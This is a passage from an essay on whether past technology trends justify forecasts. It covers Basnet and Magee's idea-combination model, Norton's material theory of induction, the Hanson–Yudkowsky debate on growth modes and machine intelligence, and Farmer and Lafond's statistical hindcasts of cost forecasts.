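and the pool grows exponentially at the rate K = ln(1 + P/2). If a quarter of attempts succeed, it grows by 12.5 per cent per step and doubles in about six steps.

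In the model so far, inventors could combine the same two ideas forever, which is unrealistic. Basnet and Magee therefore let each basic idea appear only once in any combination. With n basic ideas, there can then be at most 2^n − 1 ideas in all, or 1,023 if n is 10. The pool now follows an S-curve, growing exponentially at first, then slowing and stopping as the combinations run out.

Growth restarts in the model only when science supplies new basic ideas. A new one arrives each time scientific understanding grows by a factor R, and it roughly doubles the number of possible combinations. Science depends on instruments, so the size of the pool limits how far understanding can advance. Basnet and Magee ran simulations that began with five basic ideas. When R was 1.5, the pool grew at about 0.12 per step, close to the rate given by the formula. When R was 5, the pool repeatedly stalled and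 grew at an average of only about 0.04.

The last stage connects ideas to the performance of a particular device. A change to one component usually affects others, and a new idea is worth adopting only if it improves the device as a whole. Let d be the number of components that each change affects, counting the one the engineer meant to change. The larger d is, the fewer new ideas the device can absorb. Performance also depends on some dimension that engineers can alter, raised to a power A (ignoring its sign). If they halve the size of the features on a chip, it can do about eight times as much computing per unit of volume, so A is 3. The capacity of a blast furnace per dollar is roughly proportional to its size, so A is 1. The model's result is

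annual rate of improvement = K × A/d.

Suppose that K is 0.12 a year and two devices draw on the same pool of ideas. A device with A = 3 and d = 1 would double its performance about every two years, while one with A = 1 and d = 3 would take about 17 years.

The exponential result depends heavily on the assumption that every idea gets a new trial at every step, so that inventive effort grows as fast as the pool. If inventors made the same number of attempts each year, the pool would grow by a constant amount and its percentage growth would fall towards zero. Basnet and Magee acknowledge this assumption and support it with evidence of roughly exponential growth in patents, research spending and engineering graduates. Someone has to pay for that effort, so demand also matters. The result also requires that the proportion of successful attempts not fall as the pool grows, and that science keep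 supplying basic ideas. Basnet and Magee chose the values in their simulations for convenience, so the model must be fitted to data before it can predict an actual rate.

In this model, the pool of ideas is a common driver, available to builders of both relay machines and chips, but A and d are properties of the device. The model therefore implies that the slope of the trend should change when a device with different values of A and d takes over. It gives some reason to expect computing to keep improving after the integrated circuit, but no reason to expect the chip's rate unless the successor has a similar ratio of A to d. The evidence for this part of the model is encouraging but still thin. Integrated circuits have improved about seven times as fast as combustion engines, and their A is at least three times as large, but Basnet and Magee admit that two cases are not a rigorous test.

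### The argument from survival

The central argument for the function view does not depend on any of these explanations. If a trend survives a change of mechanism, its persistence cannot be due to that mechanism. Computing stayed on its trend after tubes replaced relays and after transistors replaced tubes, so neither relays nor tubes can explain why the trend continued. Something present both before and after each change must have sustained it, so its survival is evidence of a common driver. This is why Kurzweil stresses that the acceleration did not start with integrated circuits, since growth that came before them may well outlast them. The argument also answers part of Kim's worry about jade, because the physics of relays cannot explain improvement that continued without them.

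The trend could still have survived without a common cause. A shop may stay open for a century under five owners because it stands on a busy street, or because each owner had his own reasons for running it and happened to find a buyer. Likewise, each computing technology might have improved for its own reasons, and a successor might have been available each time by luck. Several lucky transitions in a row seem less likely than a common cause, but how much less depends on the number of independent transitions and on how the analyst selected the machines.

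The shared cause may also be more physical than the function view suggests. Moravec himself calls miniaturization the keynote of progress in computing, because smaller parts have less inertia, use less energy and fit more closely together. Moving parts shrank from gears to relay contacts to small bunches of electrons, and switches then shrank from thumb-sized tubes to fly-sized transistors to specks on a chip. So engineers followed one physical strategy through every segment of the trend, even though the mechanisms changed. If that strategy sustained the trend, the trend has a common driver, but one that must run into trouble as parts approach the size of atoms. We can't tell from the trend's survival so far whether the driver was miniaturization or something that can outlast it.

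### Unknown drivers and unknown limits

The main objection to the function view is that an unidentified driver has unknown limits. Engineers could foresee the vacuum tube's limit from how it worked, but a forecaster who doesn't know what has kept computing on its trend has no comparable way to tell when that driver will stop.

One of Basnet and Magee's simulations shows how this could happen. It began with ten basic ideas and a slow supply of new ones from science. The pool grew smoothly for a long time, much as it did in the runs that never stalled, so the early part of the curve showed no sign of the coming stall. Growth stopped when inventors used up the available combinations before science had supplied another basic idea.

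Kurzweil considers a version of this objection, in which critics compare exponential trends to rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they run short of food and space. He answers that the resources behind technological evolution are "relatively unbounded". These resources are the growing power of the tools themselves and the variety that comes from human ingenuity and changing markets. He accepts that matter and energy limit how much computing is possible, but does not expect those limits to matter in this century. He does not list money as a resource, although his model produces the acceleration only if spending grows exponentially. Spending on computers cannot outgrow the rest of the economy forever. If it levelled off, his equations would still give exponential growth, but the doubling time would stop shrinking.

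A better reply is that people have relied on many useful regularities before anyone could properly explain them. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that each doubling of the total number of airplanes built cut the cost of building one by the same percentage. Analysts later applied his rule to the airplanes and ships of the Second World War. Wright suggested causes, such as workers' growing experience and better tools, but the formal models that Basnet and Magee cite began only in 1986, with one by John Muth, and it would have been a mistake to ignore the rule for those fifty years.

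But Wright's rule was about making the same design repeatedly. Muth's model treats improvement as a random search through a fixed set of possible techniques, so improvements become rarer as workers find the best ones. He argued that costs for fixed designs do level off, a limit that nobody could have inferred from the rule alone. A wartime planner estimating the cost of the next few hundred bombers could safely have ignored this limit, but it would matter to someone extending the rule to a vastly longer production run. Using a composite trend to forecast the next few years of chips is more like the planner's case, while using it to predict how fast a device nobody has built will improve goes well outside the conditions in which the trend has held.

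## The view that only known causes justify a projection

Wright's rule served wartime planners well because the next few hundred bombers came out of much the same factories as the ones before. Some philosophers and forecasters think that only knowledge of such causes justifies a projection. In their view, a past trend gives no reason to expect anything until someone knows what produced it and has grounds for thinking that the same causes will continue.

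### Bismuth and wax

The philosopher of science John Norton makes the general case in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) by comparing two inferences. One is that because some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, all samples of bismuth do. The other is that because some samples of wax melt at 91°C, all samples of wax do. They have the same form, but the first is so safe that chemistry books print melting points after measurements of a few samples, while the second is poor. The difference comes from facts about the materials. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which need not be alike.

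Norton thinks that every induction is justified by a fact about its subject matter, which he calls a material postulate, and that no universal rule could justify it instead. A rule such as "nature is uniform" is false if it covers everything, because most things change, and limiting it to the things that are uniform turns it into a statement about particular subjects. Goodman had asked why we may project "samples of one material agree" and not some artificial rule. Norton answers that chemists found out which substances have uniform samples, which was quite hard to know before Lavoisier's work in the late eighteenth century.

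The theory also covers curve fitting. When a straight line and a more complicated curve fit the same points about equally well, people usually choose the line and say it is simpler. Norton thinks this appeal to simplicity stands in for facts about the subject. Someone plotting growth will try an exponential curve before a fifth-degree polynomial, even though the exponential equals a polynomial with infinitely many terms, because exponentials appear in the laws that govern growth. Nobody has established such a law for computing, though Kurzweil's equations and Basnet and Magee's model are attempts to supply one.

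### Looking for a fact about the next technology

A projection from integrated circuits to an unknown successor would be easiest to justify if computing technologies generally improved at similar rates, just as samples of an element generally share their properties. The evidence is against this. On Moravec's figures, the doubling time roughly halved after 1940, and the rates that Singh and colleagues estimated differ enormously from one technology domain to another. Computing technologies therefore seem to vary as samples of wax do, unlike samples of bismuth.

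Experience with wax can still support some projections. Someone who has melted several waxes can't predict the next one's melting point, but can be fairly sure that a kitchen stove will be hot enough. Similarly, past computing technologies may support the forecast that the next one will improve a great deal, but not that it will double in value every sixteen months.

A fact about one of the common drivers might support a projection better. People will probably go on wanting cheap calculation and paying for research, which is a reason to expect engineers to look for a successor. It is a weaker reason to expect them to find one in time, and it doesn't show how fast the successor would improve. If Basnet and Magee are right, an engineer could estimate that rate, relative to a chip's, from how strongly the new device's performance depends on its dimensions and how many components each change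 affects. But the engineer would first have to know what the device is.

In his argument from survival, Kurzweil tries to avoid the difficulty by inferring a common driver from the trend itself. Norton discusses a famous inference of the same type. Early in the twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin showed that roughly a dozen methods of measuring Avogadro's number, which gives the size of atoms, produced about the same value. This would be an astonishing coincidence if there were no atoms. Such an inference depends on a judgment about what would have happened without the common cause, and physicists generally agreed that the methods would not have kept giving the same number without atoms. In the computing trend, by contrast, the doubling times of the segments differed by a factor of two or more, so the only coincidence to explain is that rapid improvement continued.

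Norton holds that a material postulate justifies an inference even if the person making the inference is unaware of the postulate. A driver that nobody has identified could therefore justify Kurzweil's projection. But the postulate has to be true, as Norton stresses in his later work, and a forecaster who can't name it can't check it. Norton sees being able to check it as the practical benefit of his approach. Nobody can say how risky it is in general to reason from "some" to "all", but people can gather evidence about a specific claim that the inference depends on, such as that research spending will hold up.

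### The same causes or just a likeness

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how suddenly machine intelligence might transform the economy. The debate, which appeared on a blog and later as a book, was largely about what we can infer from past trends.

Yudkowsky distrusted inferences from similarity. Two things that share one property may not share another. An abacus and a computer chip can both be used to add, but nobody could have designed the chip by making it resemble an abacus. The chip adds because its designers understood addition well enough to arrange transistors to perform it, and it would work just as well if no abacus had ever existed.

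Yudkowsky accepted that similar things often behave alike when the same causes produce them. He worried about extending a regularity across a change in its causes without describing those causes. He would not have bet against someone who extended Moore's law from 2008 to 2015, but he thought that extending it past the arrival of machines that think far faster than people was different, even if the trend had been perfectly steady until then. So whether a projection is superficial depends on what changes between the data and the forecast. Even stable causes don't guarantee that a trend will continue. He pointed out that house prices had risen for a long time and then fallen, without any tremendous change in what drives them.

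Yudkowsky's main argument concerned the engineers behind the computing trend. From relays onwards, they all thought with human brains, which did not get faster during the century. If their thinking helped to set the pace, the whole record shows only how computing progresses at one speed of thought. If minds a million times faster took over the research, ten years would contain ten million years of thought. Yudkowsky argued that progress ought to speed up, and that it would be very strange if computers still doubled in performance every eighteen months. He did not say how much faster progress would be, or even whether it would still be exponential, since it might quickly reach the limits of physics and stop.

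Yudkowsky called this kind of reasoning a *weak inside view*. In psychology, the inside view is a forecast from the details of a case, and the outside view is a forecast from the record of similar cases, though which cases count as similar is disputed. The weak inside view uses knowledge of causes to predict only a direction. He would trust it over an extrapolation if it drew on deeper causes and the considerations heavily favored one side.

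One reply was that human thought is only part of what designs a chip. Engineers have used faster and faster computers in their work, yet the doubling time has hardly shortened, perhaps because each generation of chips poses harder problems and needs more computing help to keep up the same pace. This is good evidence that faster thinking brings less than proportional gains. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because if thinking became a million times faster, progress would still be about four times as fast even if it rose only with the tenth root of thinking speed. But the reply shows why he was right not to name a number, and it would matter more for AI that does AI research at only a few times human speed.

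### One record and three explanations

Yudkowsky also objected that his opponents' theories could fit the data without being constrained by them, since quite different abstractions would have fitted equally well. This objection applies even where no cause has changed.

Moore's law shows how this happens. The same record is compatible with the view that performance depends on the passage of time, on the money invested, or on the amount of thinking that researchers have done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that performance P doubles every two years while yearly investment I doubles every year. Starting both at 1, we can write

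P = 2^(t/2), or equally P = √I,

since I = 2^t. The two formulas agree exactly for as long as investment keeps doubling. If investment levels off, the first says that performance will keep growing and the second says that it will stop. A third formula replaces t with E, the years of thinking that the research community has done at human speed. It also gives the same values until researchers start to think faster. If they thought ten times as fast, performance would double about every ten weeks.

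This looks like Goodman's riddle, but unlike the person with the emeralds, the forecaster can sometimes test the competing explanations before the successor arrives, because investment has grown at different rates in different technologies. Basnet and Magee cite a comparison of 28 technologies in which patenting effort did not predict the rate of improvement, which is some evidence against a simple dependence on effort. There is no comparable test of the explanation based on thinking speed, because nobody has observed a faster-thinking species develop chips.

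Yudkowsky's own target was a family of economic growth models in which people make new ideas by combining old ones. If they combine three at a time, N ideas offer

N! / (3! × (N − 3)!)

possible combinations, which comes to about 166 million for a thousand ideas. The models conclude that there will always be far more ideas than people can explore, so growth depends on the number of explorers. Yudkowsky replied that this conclusion is the only part of the theory that does any work. If the model fits the history of growth, the fit may support the claim that ideas outnumber explorers, but it is no evidence that people combine ideas in threes. (He also doubted the claim itself, since his friends in venture capital would have laughed at an unlimited supply of really good ideas.)

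The same objection applies to Basnet and Magee's model. Many other accounts of invention could share its assumptions about effort and success rates, so a good fit to the data would not show that inventors combine ideas in pairs or what would happen once effort stopped growing.

### Foraging, farming and industry

Hanson based his own forecast on a much longer record. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted 54 estimates of world product, the market value of everything people produce, going back two million years. There is no direct evidence of output for most of that time, so the economic historian Brad De Long had inferred it from population, assuming that people lived near subsistence. Hanson described this history as a series of modes, each a period of exponential growth. A new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy and eventually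 dominates it.

If x and y are the contributions of an old and a new mode, he combined them as

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

When a is 1, this is an ordinary sum. When a is very large, C nearly equals the larger contribution, so the economy switches abruptly to the new mode's growth rate. A small a makes the change gradual. Hanson's preferred version had the following modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed compared with the previous mode |
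|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

The late date for industry reflects a very gradual transition. The actual doubling time was then about 15 years, compared with 6.3 years in the model. Hanson explained the difference by saying that the world was still in the middle of the transition.

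This is a composite trend, with world product as its functional measure and the modes as its segments. Hanson projected the size of the jumps between modes, whereas Kurzweil extended one line through all his segments. Hanson assumed that the speed-up at each transition, and the amount of growth before the next transition, come from distributions that do not change over time, so past transitions can serve as samples. If the next speed-up matched a past one, the economy's new doubling time would be 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.

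One of the three speed-ups Hanson used was the change from animal brains to foraging. The largest animal brains had doubled in size about every 34 million years, and he admitted that this is not obviously a growth in world product. Including it gives him a third sample but changes what he is measuring, a little like Goodman's switch from emeralds to roses.

In the paper's December 2000 version, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. In 2008, he presented the argument to engineers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, using an industrial doubling time of 15 years. He put the past speed-ups at 60 to 250 times and the next doubling time at a week to a month, but dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months.

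The article offers a cause as well as the pattern. Human labour is the one thing that has always been scarce, and about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. If machines could do most mental work as well as people, companies could build workers much faster than families can raise and educate them, and the cost of a worker would fall as fast as the cost of computing. This argument is about as qualitative as Yudkowsky's. It explains why growth would speed up but doesn't give a rate, so Hanson needed the pattern to get from "much faster" to a matter of weeks.

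### Hammers and their uses

Yudkowsky said that the resemblance between these transitions was superficial. Hanson (2008) answered in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that nobody can reason without ignoring some details, and that whether a feature is deep or superficial depends on the purpose. To work out how hard a hammer hits, one needs its length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses in recoil, but not its colour. To decide whether it would look good on a wall, one should consider its colour and texture, and might sensibly compare it with a mask. Hanson claimed that research on innovation and economic growth supplies useful abstractions for the arrival of machine minds, and that in those terms the earlier transitions are relevantly similar to it. Yudkowsky preferred to think in terms of "optimization", which is also an abstraction and means roughly the power of a process such as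 evolution or human thought to find good designs.

Hanson is right about this, so nobody can dismiss a composite trend just because it leaves out the mechanisms. But the hammer example works because we already know from mechanics that the mass of the head affects the force of the blow and the colour doesn't. Someone who knew no mechanics could not tell which of the two matters by inspecting the hammer. In computing, calculations per dollar is clearly the right abstraction for deciding what a buyer gets, but we don't know whether it is the right one for predicting how fast the next device will improve.

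Hanson chose between abstractions by how much they had been tested. In the debate he said that it is far too easy to invent new ones, and that he preferred those that hundreds of economists had spent decades checking against data and against each other. This is sensible advice about new theories in general, and Yudkowsky's was new and largely untested. But economists have tested their models on economies run by people, so the models' success is good evidence that they will work for other such economies and weaker evidence that they will work for one in which the workers are machines.

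In a later post, *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky suggested listing the past events without their labels and asking how much evidence they provide about the future event. Hanson had used the word "singularity" for the start of farming, the start of industry and whatever comes next. Yudkowsky thought that, without the shared word, we can learn rather little about self-improving machines from the spread of agriculture. Hanson had warned that people always find excuses for treating their own case as an exception, but it is just as easy to put a shared label on different events.

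### Shapira's bomb

Hanson kept making the forecast. Liron Shapira, who largely shares Yudkowsky's worries about AI, replied to a later statement of it in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. Shapira saw a pattern in the table of growth modes but did not know what rule of inference was supposed to lead from that pattern to the next mode.

Shapira asked readers to imagine a single 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York and to predict whether it would cause human extinction. They would consider the energy released and the loss of such a large region. Nobody would dispute their prediction on the grounds that the bomb would change the economy in minutes, while past economic transitions took much longer. Shapira asked why the history of transitions should be irrelevant here but relevant to AI. He suspected that people first work out what will happen from causes and then call the trend relevant only if it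 agrees with their answer, in which case the trend contributes nothing to the prediction.

Hanson answered in the comments that Shapira had offered no other basis for estimating rates and had only appealed to uncertainty. Shapira replied that computer science can constrain an unprecedented future in ways that historical trends can't. That may be true of what machines will be able to do, but computer science doesn't provide a rate of economic growth, which is what Hanson had estimated.

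Shapira's dilemma is weaker than it looks, because choosing a relevant record can take much less causal knowledge than making a forecast without one. A doctor who sees that a patient has broken a wrist can use the usual recovery time for wrists without being able to derive it from the biology of bone. Similarly, it takes very little economics to see that a bomb is not a new way of producing goods. Once chosen, the record supplies a number that the causal reasoning could not. For Hanson's forecast, though, crude causal knowledge isn't enough to choose the record. Farming, industry and machine labour are clearly all new ways of producing things, but it is hard to tell whether this similarity has anything to do with a hundredfold speed-up.

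### Ruling out other abstractions

If an abstraction is good when it suits its purpose, Hanson needs to show that rival abstractions suit that purpose less well. Among the curves he compared, a hyperbola had an average error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004, while a sum of four exponentials had an error of 1.8 per cent. Part of the better fit must come from having more adjustable numbers, since four exponentials have eight and a simple hyperbola has two or three.

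His preferred version of the growth-mode model, the one in the table, had an error of 1.7 per cent, hardly better than that of the sum of exponentials. Yet the sum implies a next doubling time of between about two and a half weeks and four years, depending on which past speed-up recurs, and its slowest forecast is about 90 times slower than the preferred version's slowest. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998) had given a range of one month to four years. The later forecast of one to two weeks came from changing the model and some of the prehistoric data, not from any news about the economy. This is what Yudkowsky meant by an abstraction that the data do not constrain.

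A comment on the forum post *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* identifies a more basic problem with comparing fits. Anyone can write

y = f(t) + e,

where f is a favourite curve and e is the error. If they say nothing about how large or how patterned the errors should be, then "every model then fits", even if f has the shape of the Manhattan skyline. The differences between Hanson's percentages are hard to interpret without such an account of the errors.

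One can also check the preferred model against later growth. In its formula, the economy's growth rate is the average of the two modes' rates when they contribute equally. Hanson's fit put that point in 2020, so world product should by then have been doubling every twelve or thirteen years. According to the post *Hyperbolic growth*, the doubling that ended in 1975 took 15 years, the next took 20, and the one after that has taken longer still. Growth has been slowing, whereas under the model it should be speeding up toward a 6.3-year doubling time. This counts against that version of the model, but not against the broader idea of growth modes, which could still hold with a different industrial rate.

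The same post offers a rival description of the whole history as one continuous acceleration followed by a stall, with no separate modes. Since the year 0, successive doublings of output have taken roughly 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. On a simple hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the figures roughly fit this pattern until the 1970s.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, describes a possible cause of both the acceleration and the stall. More ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. Around 1880, people in richer societies began to have fewer children as output rose, which broke the loop, and growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards. In Hanson's growth-mode model, the fairly steady growth of the twentieth century is the normal behaviour of a mode, which ends when a faster mode appears. In the feedback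 account, growth is steady because more output no longer leads to more people, and it would accelerate again if output could be turned into workers in some other way, such as through machine labour. Machine labour could therefore speed up growth under both accounts, which is also Hanson's causal argument, but only the growth-mode model predicts an increase of about a hundredfold.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later proposed a test for both sides. Each side should write down how much further improvement it expects from a given investment in improvement, and say which possible relationships between the two it thinks history has ruled out. Hanson would then have to say what in the record rules out the feedback account, while Yudkowsky would have to say how the pace of chip design depends on the speed of thought and what past observation could have shown him wrong.

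### How much causal knowledge is enough

The causal view would be too strict if it required a full mechanism. It would have ruled out planners' use of Wright's rule and even the inference about bismuth. Chemists relied on the uniformity of elements long before physicists of the 1920s explained it by the quantum behaviour of electrons. An imperfect generalization about elements justified the inference. Sulphur, for instance, has several forms with different melting points.

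Norton's theory therefore requires less than Yudkowsky does. A well-supported generalization may be enough, even if nobody can explain it. But chemists could test whether elements are uniform on many samples of dozens of elements. The corresponding generalization for computing is that a new technology continues the trend of the one it replaces. Kurzweil's five technologies provide only four changes to test this kind of generalization, and Hanson's three economic modes provide only two.

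The knowledge needed to justify a projection plausibly depends on what is being predicted. To predict that chips will keep improving for a few years, it may be enough to know that the same companies are using much the same methods and have not reached a physical limit. Predicting that some successor will take over requires reason to think that demand and research will continue and that better devices are physically possible. Predicting how fast the successor will improve requires knowing which features determine rates of improvement and whether the successor will have them, which nobody yet knows for an unidentified device.

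It takes less knowledge to cast doubt on a projection than to replace it. If research spending has helped to sustain the trend and is about to collapse, a forecaster should trust the line less, even with no idea what the new rate will be. Yudkowsky's weak inside view is most convincing when used this way, to cast doubt on a projection. *Model Combination and Adjustment*, a post that looks for a position between his and Hanson's, recommends the outside view for familiar projects such as writing a textbook, and a very well-informed inside view for the speed of successive steps in a single computation. Where the causes are poorly understood and unlike those of past cases, the post says that what to do "remains a matter of debate". The rate of improvement of an unknown successor to the chip is a case of this last kind.

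More facts might not end that debate. *The Facts of the Matter*, a critique of Norton's theory published online in 2022, argues that the main disputes about induction concern its proper standards and aims, which material facts do not settle. The 2008 exchange partly fits this description. Hanson and Yudkowsky could look at the same history of growth and still disagree about whether a plausible but untested causal argument should outweigh a tested abstraction applied far outside the conditions in which economists had tested it.

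Norton does allow one kind of justification that doesn't require knowing the causes. People accept a good car mechanic's diagnosis because the mechanic is usually right, even if neither they nor the mechanic can fully explain the method. The method's reliability justifies accepting the diagnosis, and that reliability depends partly on the world, since no method reliably beats a casino. If forecasters who extended composite trends had usually been right, that record could justify the next extension even if the causes were still unknown.

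## The view that past forecasting accuracy decides

Someone who forecasts decades ahead may wait a lifetime to build a track record. A *hindcast* avoids this wait. The forecaster uses only data up to some past date to forecast the years that followed, then compares the forecasts with what happened. Some statisticians who study technology think such tests should decide how far to trust a trend. They leave open why technologies improve, use a simple model of how costs have fallen, and calculate how large its errors would have been.

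### Fitting the past and forecasting it

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. The formulas included a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year, and Wright's rule, which forecasts cost from the total number of units ever made. Wright's rule gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past costs well but forecast so erratically that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. It had more terms to adjust, so it could fit accidents of the past that did not recur. The statisticians therefore judge a formula by its forecasts and give little weight to how well it fits past data.

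The two laws did about equally well because production usually grew exponentially, so both fit the same record, just as time and investment can both account for Moore's law. In a later hindcast, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecasts from the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Such tests can't show whether time or production drives costs down. A forecaster who only wants next year's cost can ignore the question, at least until production stops growing at its usual pace.

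### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived how large the errors of such forecasts ought to be. Let y be the logarithm of a technology's performance, such as calculations per dollar. (They used the logarithm of cost, which only reverses the sign.) In their model,

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n,

where μ is the *drift*, or average yearly improvement, and n is *noise*, a random shock with mean zero and variance s². In the simplest version, the shocks in different years are independent. They are also permanent. After an unusually good year, improvement continues from the new level, and nothing pulls the technology back to its old line.

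The forecaster doesn't know μ, and so estimates it as the average of the last m yearly changes. The forecast for t years ahead is the latest value plus t times this estimate. It can go wrong in two ways. Future shocks will push the technology off course, and since there are t of them, each with variance s², together they have a variance of ts². The estimated drift is also somewhat wrong, because it includes the average of m past shocks, which has a variance of s²/m. That mistake recurs in every year of the forecast, so after t years it is t times as large and its variance is t² times as large. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

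error variance = s²(t + t²/m).

With 20 yearly changes of data, the variance is s²(10 + 100/20) = 15s² at ten years and s²(40 + 1,600/20) = 120s² at 40 years. Future shocks account for two-thirds of the variance at ten years but one-third at 40 years, with the rest coming from not knowing the drift exactly.

Farmer and Lafond's data give an s of about 0.24 for the price of a transistor. A typical error (one standard deviation) is then a factor of about 2.5 at ten years and 14 at 40 years. Because the forecaster also has to estimate s, large misses are somewhat more common than these figures imply, especially when m is small.

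### 6,391 forecasts

Farmer and Lafond gathered all the cost and price series they could find and had 66 after removing near-duplicates. These covered chemicals, computer hardware, energy, household goods, food and DNA sequencing. They kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. For each one, they estimated the drift from five yearly changes, forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead, then moved forward a year and did it again. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's estimated noise so that they could pool errors from technologies as different as beer and memory chips.

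The forecasts overlap a great deal. A surprise in 1995 will cause errors in forecasts made from both 1990 and 1991, so the 6,391 forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests. To allow for this, the researchers used the model to generate artificial price histories as long as the real ones, hindcast those in the same way, and checked whether the real errors looked like the artificial ones.

The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. Farmer and Lafond dealt with this by letting each shock spill over into the next year. The noise in year t becomes

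n(t) = v(t) + θ × v(t − 1),

where the v's are independent and θ is the share that carries over. If θ is positive, good years tend to follow good years, and shocks cancel each other out less. A θ of 0.63 brought the predicted errors into line with the real ones at almost every horizon. For m = 20, this correction raises 15s² to about 27s² and 120s² to about 222s².

The typical error in a 40-year forecast of transistor prices is then a factor of about 36. At the average rate in this series, the price would fall by a factor of nearly 500 million over the same period, so an error of that size means the forecast is only about seven years early or late.

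One weakness of the correction is that they chose θ = 0.63 because it matched the errors. Averaging the estimates from the individual series gave only about 0.25, which they rejected as too small. They suspect that the series are too short to estimate θ properly. Alternatively, the drift itself may sometimes change, which would also make the errors larger than the simple formula implies. There is some evidence against frequent changes, since when they estimated the drift from longer periods, up to 16 years, the errors shrank about as much as they should if the drift were constant.

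The choice of technologies also makes the method look more accurate than it is. The 13 series that Farmer and Lafond dropped include crude oil, which did not get cheaper, and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by more than 10 per cent a year. They could see from the whole record that these had not improved, but a forecaster at the time might have seen the oil price fall for five years and predicted that it would keep falling. Even for the technologies that did improve, forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to overestimate progress, though few of the series are long enough to show this.

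### Few changes of mechanism

A composite trend includes changes of mechanism, so the hindcasts support extending it only if the tested series include such changes too. Farmer and Lafond don't mark them, but there seem to be very few, judging by the names of the series. Most concern a single chemical or a single type of device. DNA sequencing is the clearest exception, because laboratories began switching around 2008 from the older Sanger method to machines that read huge numbers of fragments at once. It is also by far the noisiest of the 53 series, with an s of 0.83. The next highest is 0.38, for memory chips. But the sequencing series covers only 13 years, which allows forecasts of at most seven years.

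At most a handful of the 53 series cross a change of mechanism, and none has a succession of changes like the one from relays to chips. The transistor series may include some discrete transistors, and the makers of black-and-white televisions replaced tubes with transistors at some point. Manufacturers may also have changed how they made some of the chemicals, but a price series would not show such a change.

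Only nine of the series are long enough to test a 20-year forecast, and only one, the price of milk in the United States, can test a forecast more than 34 years ahead. The 40-year error for every other technology is therefore an extrapolation.

The six information-technology series in the 2011 study by Nagy and colleagues have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Five of them go back to the nineteenth century and cover several successive mechanisms, but the study fitted curves to the whole record and did not test forecasts. Its finding that doubling times had been shrinking therefore rests on those fits. Nagy and colleagues warned that fits to past data are unreliable guides to the future, even when the analyst penalizes complicated curves. They also asked how anyone who allows two trends, joined at a break, can know that there won't be a third.

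Farmer and Lafond cite this work and accept that a constant drift may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. If doubling times do keep shrinking, a drift estimated from the past 20 years will be too low. More recently, however, Coyle and Hampton (2023) found in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly but had been falling more slowly since the mid-2010s.

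### When the drift changes

The error formula allows for uncertainty about the drift but assumes that the drift stays constant. That assumption is doubtful when the mechanism changes. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (Benson and Magee, 2018) gives measured improvement rates from 3.1 to 65 per cent a year. This range is narrower than the one Singh and colleagues estimated from patents, partly because researchers had measured only about 30 technology domains directly. Figures from Magee's group in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) show that rates differ even between mechanisms that serve the same function.

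| Function | Mechanism | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Storing information | Integrated circuit | 43.2% |
| Storing information | Magnetic | 31.9% |
| Storing information | Optical | 27.1% |
| Transmitting information | Electrical | 14.3% |
| Transmitting information | Wireless | 50.4% |
| Transmitting information | Optical | 65.1% |

Someone who had followed electrical transmission for decades could have known its drift very precisely and still had little idea how fast optical transmission would improve. At these rates, electrical transmission doubles its performance in about five years, and optical transmission in little more than one.

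A smaller change in drift can also make a long forecast badly wrong. Suppose performance doubles every two years for ten years, then every three years under a successor technology. By year 40, it is 32 times lower than a forecast that assumed doubling every two years throughout, even with no noise.

To include this in the formula, suppose that the successor takes over after c years, and that its drift differs from the old one by a random amount with mean zero and variance w². For t greater than c,

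error variance = s²(t + t²/m) + w²(t − c)².

Collecting more data on the old technology increases m, which reduces the t²/m term but doesn't change the last term. The three storage rates in the table have a standard deviation of about 0.08, which gives a rough idea of w. If the change comes after ten years, the last term is about 5.8 at 40 years. Adding this to the corrected variance for transistor prices raises the typical error from a factor of 36 to a factor of about 74. Three rates are very little evidence for this number. A proper estimate of w would need a sample of transitions, because extra years of data within a segment don't improve the estimate.

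The forecaster is better off if the successor already exists and has a record of its own. Benson and Magee extend the trends of the old and new technologies separately and find where they cross. If the new one starts out 100 times worse but gains on the old one by 0.5 a year on a natural logarithmic scale, it catches up after ln(100)/0.5, or about nine years. After the crossing, the composite trend takes on the new technology's slope. Benson and Magee tested this on music and video, comparing how much of each a dollar could deliver by post on discs and over the internet. They concluded that the crossing points were a useful guide to when people would start to adopt the internet on a large scale, though with considerable uncertainty. The method needs data on the successor, so forecasters can't use it for one that nobody has identified.

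### Slowdowns and jumps

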